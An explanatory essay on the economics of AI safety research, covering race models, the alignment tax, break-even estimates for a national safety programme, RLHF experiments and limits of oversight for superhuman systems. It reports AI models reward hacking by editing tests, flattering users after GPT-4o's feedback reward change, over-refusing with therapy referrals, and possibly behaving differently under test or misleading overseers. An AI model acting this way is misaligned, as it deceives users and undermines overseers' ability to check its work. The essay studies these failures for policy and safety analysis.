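National safety research can also change who is ahead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ):

p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power. When the alignment tax θ is positive, more powerful systems are harder to make safe. It could be zero or negative if, for example, customers refused to buy unsafe self-driving cars.

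With identical developers, cheaper computing increases total risk when θ is greater than α/β and reduces it when θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and two developers each get four times as much computing power and divide it as before. Their performance doubles. If θ is 2, each developer's odds of safety fall from 4 to 2, and the chance that neither causes a disaster falls from 64% to 44%. If θ is 0, the odds rise to 8 and the chance to 79%. Rosenblatt's claim that the alignment tax is often negative therefore means that θ is often smaller than α/β.

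Jensen and colleagues also studied subsidies for a single developer. A small subsidy can increase risk because the developer uses it to compete harder. A large enough subsidy brings the risk close to zero because rivals can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. Subsidising the more cautious developer reliably reduces risk only if that developer is much more cautious than the others. These results assume that the prize for winning has a fixed value. If better performance were also valuable in itself, a developer with a lead that rivals could not close might keep spending on performance.

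### Research that makes waiting cheaper

So far, better safety has mainly made dangerous systems more attractive to use. It can also reduce what competitors lose by holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause while a safety threshold advances at a steady rate. There is no risk while the more capable firm is below the threshold, but while it is above, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

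Suppose the firms are level, their profits grow by 20% a year if both race, and the threshold advances at half the racing speed. Keeping to the threshold lowers their annual profit growth by 10 percentage points, so both do better by pacing themselves if racing brings a steady disaster risk of more than 10% a year. If the threshold advances at 80% of racing speed, pacing lowers growth by only 4 points, so both do better by pacing if the risk is above 4%. But each firm may still race because it expects the other to, and Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress does not rule this out. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since one can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

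In Fudenberg and Koh's model, research that makes it less dangerous to run ahead of the threshold favours racing, while research that moves the threshold forward faster favours pacing. A defence ministry in a hurry might well prefer research that lets it deploy early. The model takes the speed of safety progress as given, so it cannot show which kind of research competitors would fund.

### What the record on risk compensation allows

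Risk compensation is an older idea from the study of accidents. *Notes on risk compensation* cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that American drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, and reports that the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR motor racing. But Modeling Cooperation says that the effect usually reduces the benefit of everyday devices such as seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it.

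Early safety improvements in aviation probably increased the total number of crashes by making flying worthwhile. Nobody would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, because an airline gains little from flying recklessly, whereas a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. This difference fits the idea of a performance ceiling. Competitive AI development seems closer to motor racing while a small lead is valuable.

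These cases show that the effect is real in some settings and that its size varies widely, but they give no estimate for AI. The post suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have made labs more comfortable releasing more capable models. It offers this as a conjecture and leaves open whether the effect is large in AI.

### Firms that sell to other firms

The race models assume a prize for finishing first, but many AI companies rent their models to other businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models one provider whose customers compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. The agencies then negotiate their fees, decide whether to pay for further training of their own, and compete for travellers. Only the agencies pay for accidents, such as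 a chatbot giving wrong legal advice about cancellations.

The provider's training benefits every agency, but the provider gets only part of the gain through bargaining. Suppose the agencies pay subscriptions and do some training themselves, the provider captures half the gain, and the benefit of its training to each agency grows with the square root of the amount. The provider will then do about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately.

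The agencies invest more in safety training than would maximise industry profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, but it ignores their losses when deciding how much to invest. Under Tsoy's formulas, five agencies selling close substitutes can invest nearly twice as much as would be most profitable for the industry. The most profitable level is not necessarily the best for the public, since industry profit leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Stronger competition can also reduce total investment in safety by cutting the agencies' profits.

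Tsoy considers only everyday errors that become rarer with more training data, and deliberately excludes catastrophic risk. He assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful. His results support the view that firms will pay for some reliability without government help, though the provider, who can improve safety for everyone, has too little incentive to do so. A subsidy to the provider could correct this.

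Tsoy's firms can buy safety one data point at a time, but exploratory research, such as looking for a new way to detect hidden goals, may require years of spending before it produces anything. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that these fixed upfront costs, together with considerable spillovers to rivals, lead AI firms to do too little safety research. Once a firm publishes or deploys a new method, its competitors can copy it without paying for the failed attempts. Trout, who works for a company in AI insurance, proposes a specialised insurer that would cover several major developers against catastrophe and so gain from research that made all of them safer. A government that funded the research would not need to recover the cost from any one firm either.

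### Which assumptions could be measured

Some of the numbers behind these results could be estimated. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which performance rises predictably with computing power, and more limited evidence that scores on some safety tests do the same. A lab could estimate the alignment tax by measuring how much extra safety training a more capable model needs to reach the same error rate. Providers' contracts would give some indication of how much providers gain from making models safer, as a share of the total benefit. These measurements all concern ordinary errors, and the relationship could be different for disasters that nobody has observed.

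Researchers could look for risk compensation by recording whether, after a safety improvement, developers and armed forces let the system work longer without supervision, gave it more dangerous tasks or shortened its testing. They could then compare total accidents and accidents per task before and after the improvement. It would be much harder to measure how bad each government thinks losing to a rival would be. In Stafford and colleagues' model, that judgement helps determine whether a safer technology lowers or raises the total risk.

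## Estimates of whether national returns cover the cost

The models so far use invented figures for the benefits, because nobody knows how many accidents a research programme would prevent or how much more people would use AI if they trusted it. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, took up this problem in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026), which considers a programme that reportedly costs $10 billion. The paper uses break-even analysis to examine whether a country could justify such spending under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), a Dutch-language web page where readers vote on claims about the investment.

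Break-even analysis starts from a programme's cost and calculates how well the programme would have to work to pay for itself. This reverses the usual cost-benefit calculation, which starts from a guess at how well the programme will work and calculates the return. Officials can then judge whether the required level of success is plausible. Even if it is, the programme may still fall short of it.

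### A break-even calculation

As an illustration, and not RAND's own calculation, suppose the programme costs $2 billion a year for five years and then reduces losses from AI accidents for ten years. A 2024 software failure unrelated to AI gives a sense of scale. A faulty update from the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers in companies, airports and other critical systems. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) puts the cost at more than $5 billion for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide.

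If AI accidents cost American firms $5 billion a year, the firms would lose $50 billion over the ten years, and the programme would break even by preventing 20% of those losses. Because the costs come before the savings, discounting raises this share. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the programme's cost has a present value of $9.2 billion, and saving $1 a year for the ten years has a present value of $7.36. The programme must then prevent 9.2/(5 × 7.36), or about 25%, of the losses. At a discount rate of 7%, it must prevent about 33%.

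| Annual losses from AI accidents | Share the programme must prevent (3% discount rate) |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 124%, so it cannot pay for itself |
| $5 billion | 25% |
| $25 billion | 5% |
| $100 billion | 1.2% |

None of these cases involves a catastrophe, so a $10 billion programme could pay for itself by preventing ordinary accidents, if they are costly enough and the research prevents enough of them. The calculation also leaves out other countries. If accidents cost the world $13 billion a year and everyone could use the research, preventing about 10% of the losses would cover the cost. A programme that prevented 15% would be worthwhile for the world but not for the United States alone.

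Estimated returns are much larger when they include the value of preventing a catastrophe. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* takes this approach, using a framework by the growth economist Chad Jones, and concludes that society should spend much more on AI safety than it does now. A rough calculation shows why such conclusions are easy to reach. If a government values each of 340 million lives at $10 million, a programme costing $10 billion pays for itself by lowering the chance that everyone dies by about three in a million. Nobody could measure so small a change or tell which research would produce it. Savings from preventing ordinary accidents are much smaller, but a finance ministry could compare them with insurance claims and repair bills.

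### Managing accidents as a national advantage

Jackson, a senior scientist at RAND, also leaves out the most extreme outcomes. He expects AI to regularly cause "normal accidents", an idea he takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct mistakes. Jackson argues that countries should therefore compete for the largest *net* benefit, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

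He describes four possible futures. All of them assume that advanced AI brings large benefits, and they differ only in its costs:

- In the first, accidents are mostly small and local, and AI brings a significant net benefit.
- In the second, larger or more frequent accidents use up most of the gains.
- In the third, damage spreads between firms and countries and slightly exceeds the benefits.
- In the fourth, the damage greatly exceeds the benefits but still falls short of human extinction or global destruction.

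Jackson then gives a hypothetical example in which one country wins the race to advanced AI and another gets it later, with accident costs 5% lower. In the second and third futures, the slower country eventually comes out ahead because costs are close to benefits. The table below shows this with invented numbers. Both countries gain 100 a year from AI, and the slower one starts five years late and bears no accident costs before then.

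| Leader's annual accident costs | Leader's annual net benefit | Slower country's annual net benefit | When the slower country has the higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 405 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 10 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | From the start |
| 120 | −20 | −14 | From the start, though both lose |

When accidents do little damage, reducing that damage by 5% is worth almost nothing compared with a five-year lead. Jackson accepts that risk management matters less in the first two futures. In the other two, he expects much of the damage to come from other countries' systems, so a country would not escape it by giving up AI altogether, even though that might seem the better option.

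Jackson's argument supports a different kind of spending from the research that RAND's March paper considers. He says a lasting strategy depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them. He suggests limiting how fast AI agents can act, keeping manual controls for power grids, and equipping data centres to shut down one misbehaving system without turning off the rest. Some of these measures could also help contain a system that had escaped its operators' control. But they would not reveal whether a model had learned the wrong goal, and Jackson says they should not replace prevention.

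Resilience also has a collective-action problem. Suppose a firm can spend 8 to remove a 10% chance of an AI accident that would cost it 100. If its business partner is equally careful, this precaution is worth 10, so the firm gains by paying for it. But if the partner's systems have a 40% chance of causing the same loss anyway, the precaution helps only in the other 60% of cases, so it is worth 6 and the firm does better by not paying. Jackson warns of this weakest-link problem, which scholars studied after the September 11, 2001, attacks, and suggests that firms co-operate or that governments take the lead.

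Jackson does not claim that governments already think this way. He finds that the main American and Chinese strategy documents include measures against AI risk but do not treat the general ability to manage it as a source of national advantage. He does not estimate what his measures would cost or save. RAND paid for the work partly from gifts, and its donors include Coefficient Giving and Longview, which also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

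### Trust and the speed of adoption

Safety research could produce national returns by increasing the use of AI as well as by preventing accidents. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) argues that when AI is unreliable, the country also loses the benefits of systems that people decide not to use. Kraprayoon cites a poll in which 32% of Americans said they trusted AI, and expects low trust to slow the adoption of uses that would help the economy. Kraprayoon recommends research on unexpected behaviour in large models, the security of AI hardware, and the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, but does not put a dollar value on the benefits.

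With the costs and timing of the earlier example, the programme would break even if it added about $1.25 billion a year to national income, or roughly 0.004% of a $30 trillion economy. Almost any noticeable effect on adoption would therefore cover the cost, but an effect just large enough to break even would be practically impossible to detect.

The argument also needs evidence that research raises trust and that trust raises adoption. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, warned Congress in 2023 that a major AI accident could destroy the American lead, much as nuclear accidents set back public acceptance of nuclear power. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) similarly argues that releasing untrustworthy models too soon scares customers away. Both predictions are plausible, but neither source measures the effect.

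Some survey results suggest that low trust does not hold adoption back very much. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already used AI, in which almost a quarter were using AI agents at least moderately but only a fifth had a mature system for governing them. The sample did not include companies that had avoided AI because they distrusted it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the share of people worldwide who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, although anxiety also rose. Firms' willingness to pay for reliability would be stronger evidence than either poll.

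Because of risk compensation, a programme could also pay for itself through faster adoption without reducing the total harm from accidents. If each use of AI became 20% less likely to cause an accident but people used it 25% more, there would be as many accidents as before.

### What firms would have done anyway

A break-even calculation should count only the benefits that would not have happened without the programme. Suppose accidents cost $5 billion a year and the programme's methods prevent 30% of them, which is above the 25% threshold. If firms would have prevented 20% anyway by developing some of those methods themselves, only the other 10% counts as a benefit of the programme.

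If public money replaces private research, the firms' savings also matter. Suppose 40% of the $10 billion pays for work that firms would otherwise fund, so total research rises by only $6 billion. If the benefits fall in proportion, the programme prevents an extra 18% of accident losses instead of 30%. Those prevented losses are worth $6.6 billion in today's money.

The government has spent $9.2 billion in today's money, which is more than the $6.6 billion in benefits. But firms have saved $3.7 billion of their own money, so the country as a whole has paid only $5.5 billion for those benefits. An official could truthfully report that the programme was worthwhile for the country, even though it added 40% less research than its budget implied.

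Kraprayoon tries to avoid funding work that companies would do anyway by choosing research they are likely to neglect. Companies already have reason to fix a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes. They have less reason to pay for fundamental research with no immediate product, or to prevent failures among many agents when nobody knows who would be liable. But Kraprayoon also proposes a consortium in which government-funded researchers would work on companies' deployment problems and the companies would keep full commercial rights to the results. That could attract companies that have useful models and computing power, but it could also pay for work they would have done themselves.

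Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, is more optimistic. It points out that the National Institutes of Health increased innovation in biotechnology without crowding out private investment. That example is less informative about AI, where a few rich companies control the most capable models and employ many of the researchers a public programme would want to hire.

### How the money is divided

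Even a programme that adds new research and pays for itself may do little for the problems that matter most for preventing a catastrophe. Suppose that spending $R billion on reliability gives the country benefits worth $5√R billion, while spending on superhuman alignment brings it no private benefit. For simplicity, this example ignores the country's share of the benefit from lower global risk.

| Reliability | Superhuman alignment | National return on the $10 billion |
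|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0 | $15.8 billion |
| $6.25 billion | $3.75 billion | $12.5 billion |
| $4 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion |

All three programmes at least break even, so a government cannot use this test to choose among them. A ministry that cared only about national returns would reject all three, spend $6.25 billion on reliability, and keep the remaining $3.75 billion, because each further dollar would return less than a dollar. The country could still spend up to 60% of the budget on superhuman alignment without losing money overall.

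The division can vary greatly between proposals. The New Lines Institute (2026) asks for $1.5 billion over five years for "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, because it considers machine learning too unreliable for the most sensitive uses. That money might produce more dependable control software without making today's large language models any easier to align. Existing budgets also favour some topics over others. *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of National Science Foundation grants, found that robustness received about 6% a year and interpretability about 2%.

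Kraprayoon says that agencies could start by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research money to assurance and security. The University of Chicago's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority* puts total federal spending on AI research well below $4 billion a year, so this would provide less than $400 million a year. The move would increase safety research at the expense of other AI research, unless agencies relabelled existing projects or took the money from work on superhuman alignment. A $10 billion programme over five years would cost $2 billion a year, more than half of total federal spending on AI research, and would probably need new money from Congress.

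Governments can cut research funding even when the returns are high. The same University of Chicago article cites a congressional committee's estimate that federally funded research returns 25–40% a year, and warns about recent and planned cuts to that research. The estimate is an average for research in general and may not apply to AI safety. But if it is even roughly right, the government was cutting research that more than paid for itself. An agency has to fund research from this year's budget, while the benefits go to firms and citizens over many years.

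*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) calls for policies that have low costs or clear benefits even if the most serious risks prove unlikely, which is close to asking that a programme pay for itself without averting a catastrophe. It also calls for policies to target only those AI development activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. A government could likewise apply more than one test to a research budget, by reserving part of it for superhuman alignment and using the break-even test only to check that the whole programme is affordable.

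## Experiments on whether alignment methods make better products

A break-even calculation depends on how much safety research improves the systems people use. Researchers have measured this for some methods by comparing an AI model before and after alignment training. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Rosenblatt cites as his main evidence that alignment pays for itself.

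### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in documents, mostly from the internet. This doesn't teach it to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request to OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories. After further training, the model wrote the story.

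OpenAI called the retrained models InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer a score. Its error on one comparison, or loss, is

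loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred, r₂ is the score of the other answer, and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model in effect gives the contractor's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

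In the last step, the language model answers new requests and the reward model scores the answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely by maximising the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to request x, π is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability that it did so before this step. The second term penalizes drift from the earlier model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β were 0.1, an answer that had become 20 times more likely would lose 0.3 points. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards unusual answers that the reward model scores highly but people would dislike.

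### The experiments of 2022

OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). At equal size, with 175 billion parameters each, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the text supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

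The last step of the training that produced these gains took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks their customers wanted done, more work on alignment was a better investment than a larger model.

But the training also lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by also rewarding the model for predicting ordinary text well, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Customers may hardly have noticed, because classifying text and answering questions made up only about 18% of their use of the models.

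InstructGPT mainly gave customers a model that did what they asked. During training, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm, and the model usually followed harmful instructions. When researchers asked for toxic text, it produced more of it than GPT-3 did.

Anthropic, a rival developer, trained for harmlessness as well. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that modest alignment measures helped larger models more and did not compromise their performance. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the alignment tax in models of different sizes. Small models did much worse on a wide variety of tests after the training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no worked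 examples and equally well when it did. The training also made models that had already specialised in code better at programming. But most of the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better than small ones.

Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflicted. Some early versions told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy, which made the models much less useful. Bai and colleagues think refusal was easier to learn than helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help. The conflict was also weaker in larger models. When they gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training a reward model, its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% at 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% at 52 billion.

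### What current methods cost

Many newer models are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training a model to reason made it less safe. Further safety training reversed this but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training the model to refuse harmful requests outright made it safer than training it on examples of reasoning about safety, but lowered accuracy more.

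Researchers have since looked for safety training methods that reduce reasoning performance less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that shorter safety reasoning gives a better trade-off between safety and reasoning performance, and describes a method that avoids changing the parts of the network most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then trains it on moderately difficult examples with verifiable rewards. It counts any fall in reasoning performance below the original model's as a tax.

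*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives a general formula:

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests. The tax is negative if safety training raises the score. The answer therefore depends on the choice of test. By raters' preferences InstructGPT had a large negative tax, but by translation scores it had a positive one.

An experiment in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) shows how much the choice can matter. The table gives two models' scores at alignment strengths of 0 and 2.

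| Test | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

The paper calls the loss of reasoning ability slight, which is accurate for Llama, but Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost 17 points. Both models became more truthful. A company selling a mathematics tutor would consider the change to Qwen a serious defect, while one selling a reference tool might welcome it.

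Developers can also reduce the cost and labour of alignment. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which an AI model replaces some human raters by comparing answers according to written principles. This makes feedback cheaper, but the AI's feedback could still raise or lower the trained model's scores. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's initial training data, on the theory that text about AI in that data affects how the model behaves. The method needs no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities, which, according to the paper, minor changes should fix.

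The broadest recent test, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. AI agents designed training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A method got no credit unless it improved every safety test the agents were working on, and the experimenters rejected it if the model became significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

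The best method for each failure also worked on a safety test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that safety training can preserve most of a model's capabilities. It doesn't show that safety training improves them, because a method only had to avoid a significant loss. Each best method was also picked from roughly 150, so a typical method may do worse. Experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and for three of these, none of their ideas both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Unlike the agents, though, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

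### Is the alignment tax negative?

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers used to expect safe AI to require significant sacrifices, and that this now looks increasingly unlikely. It also reports a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, in which about 70% rejected the view that nobody should do alignment research that might advance capabilities. But a researcher could reject that view and still believe that most alignment methods require some sacrifice.

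markovial, in *Alignment Tax*, measures the tax against an unaligned alternative. If the alternative is GPT-3 as it was before OpenAI retrained it, the tax on InstructGPT was clearly negative for most customers. But a competitor does not have to choose between a fully aligned model and one with no alignment training. It could use the same method to teach only the behaviour that customers like.

A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that part of a technique can have a small positive alignment tax even when the technique as a whole improves the system. The example is an AI system that predicts the results of an action before taking it. A developer could use these predictions to check whether the action would work and also whether it would be ethical, but the ethical check would take slightly more time.

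Anthropic's experiment included a similar alternative, models that Bai and colleagues trained only to be helpful. People found it far easier to get harmful answers from these than from models trained to be harmless too. Comparing the models trained for both with the original model mixes the benefit of helpfulness training with the effect, good or bad, of harmlessness training. A government deciding whether to subsidise harmlessness training would learn more from comparing the two kinds of trained model with each other.

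### What users reward

Users generally prefer a model that follows instructions, and the preference for InstructGPT shows how strongly. They also benefit when it makes up fewer facts, if they notice the errors. They tend to dislike needless refusals, and many aren't directly harmed when the model helps someone else do something dangerous.

Users may reward the wrong behaviour when a model flatters them. In experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality, on average, than answers without flattery. The result was the same whether they judged hypothetical cases or talked to the model live. But the experiments also showed that flattery could harm their judgement. A company that relied on user ratings to choose between a flattering model and one that didn't flatter would pick the flattering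 one.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively, according to *OpenAI GPT-4o sycophancy incident traced to user-feedback reward signal* (2026), a research note summarising OpenAI's account. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users favoured agreeable answers, and the new reward weakened the main one, which had limited flattery.

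Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs-up data score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the thumbs-up data make up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.25 points higher overall. At 50%, the flattering answer leads by the same margin. A small change in the weight a developer gives users' approval can therefore reverse what the model learns.

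Ordinary capability tests may not reveal the drawbacks of making a model more honest. Chen and colleagues reduced flattery in a small model without a significant loss in its general abilities, but their capability checks did not measure whether people liked the new answers as much. If users prefer flattery, a developer could receive lower ratings for a more honest model even when it is just as capable.

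*Reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, can also make a product worse. A programmer might ask an AI system to fix code so that it passes its tests, and the system might change the tests instead. The programmer would want the system's developer to prevent this, but might not discover the change until the software failed.

The same thing can happen during alignment training. Bai and colleagues split their raters' comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score well with the first reward model and used the second to check its progress. The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, so some of the apparent improvement came from exploiting the first model's mistakes. Larger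 reward models were harder to exploit.

Chen and colleagues reduced both reward hacking and flattery. Customers have a better reason to demand less reward hacking than less flattery, because a programmer loses something when software fails, whereas a user who enjoys flattery may never feel worse off. But training based on immediate ratings could still miss both problems. An organisation that checks results later, such as a bank that compares an AI system's forecasts with what happened, would have more reason to pay for honest answers, even if its staff liked them less at the time.

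A system's buyers and users may also want different things. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a business might want a model that keeps users on its platform for as long as possible, which may not be good for the users. Only sales and revenue can show how much buyers will pay for safer behaviour.

### Was commercial success good for safety?

Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and still defends doing so. He thought that alignment would probably require people, perhaps with AI's help, to judge a model's actions, and that researchers had to make a simple version work before they could study its failures. More ambitious methods of overseeing AI use the same techniques. He also denies that the method was very important to ChatGPT's success. He thinks a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect,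 and that somebody else would have developed the method anyway.

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI. He thinks the work on human feedback differed little from what someone trying to maximise capabilities would have done. ChatGPT also drew on WebGPT, a project that attracted alignment researchers partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Ngo considers the launch of ChatGPT one of the events that most accelerated AI, because it brought many billions of dollars into the field.

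Part of the dispute is about how much human feedback added to training by imitation. Ngo cites raters' preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT over a 175-billion-parameter model that he says had already been trained by imitation, but the larger model was the original GPT-3, which had not. Ouyang and colleagues report a more relevant comparison, in which raters preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. Human feedback clearly improved the product, but imitation had already provided part of the gain. Ngo also points to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says was trained without human feedback. This is weaker evidence, because poor training data could have caused the same behaviour.

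Christiano's defence is also in tension with Rosenblatt's argument, because Rosenblatt says companies needed the method to compete, while Christiano says it made little commercial difference in its early years. The more the method mattered to sales, the better it supports the claim of a negative tax, but the more likely it is to have brought dangerous systems closer.

Nobody has measured the size of this effect. Oliver Habryka, whose objections Ngo endorses, guessed that ChatGPT led to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, and he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback. Christiano was willing to accept a rise in total investment of about 2–5%. He estimated that ChatGPT's launch brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated closer to eight to sixteen.

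Christiano also argues that if the method had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Ngo replies that this argument can justify speeding up almost anything. If some researchers speed up investment, others speed up algorithms, and each group expects a different bottleneck to slow progress later, there may be no bottleneck left. He is also unconvinced that others would have done the work anyway, because the people most likely to do it were alignment researchers making the same excuse.

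Some critics worry that the method hides problems by training models to give answers that merely look good. The experiments on flattery support the concern about answers that merely look good, since people can prefer worse answers. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models that haven't had this training, and that the method makes it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. The GPT-4o incident gives his reply some support, because the flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to find its cause, but a developer might miss the problem if a model misled people more skilfully.

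Christiano does not claim that every improvement to the method helps with alignment. He would prioritize preventing failures too rare to show up in training, getting correct answers to questions that people cannot easily judge, and finding cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. Ordinary user ratings would give a company little reason to pay for any of this work, because users cannot reward a model for avoiding mistakes they would never have noticed.

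## Tests of how far reliability work carries over to superhuman systems

Users who might miss a mistake in an AI system's work can often ask an expert to check it. An accountant can review a tax return, and a programmer can run code. Superhuman alignment concerns systems whose work nobody can check in this way. These systems may also recognise when someone is testing them. Reliability research helps align them only if methods refined on checkable work still function when nobody can check the results.

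### What the two problems share

The two problems require much of the same engineering, including training that removes one fault without causing another, tests under unfamiliar conditions, ways to find out why a model did something, and a means of stopping the model. They differ in how anyone would know whether the work had succeeded.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, sorts research tasks by how well people can judge the results. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear standard of success. Fuzzy tasks lack one, though people do some of them well, such as spotting a bus in a photograph. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Deciding whether a very capable system is safe may be one of them. Researchers can't test the system where it could do serious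 harm, so they have to test something else, such as its honesty in experiments, and then judge how much the results reveal about its safety.

| | Ordinary reliability | Superhuman alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the output | Usually possible, at a cost | Often impossible |
| Learning from failures | Most are small enough to study and fix | One failure could be catastrophic |
| Evidence of success | Results on the task itself | Indirect tests of uncertain relevance |
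| Behaviour under test | Sometimes differs from behaviour in use | May differ without anyone noticing |

Scientists have often corrected bad judgement through trial and error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without supporting evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until later experiments showed they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on trial and error, because the experiment that exposed their mistake might be the deployment of a misaligned system.

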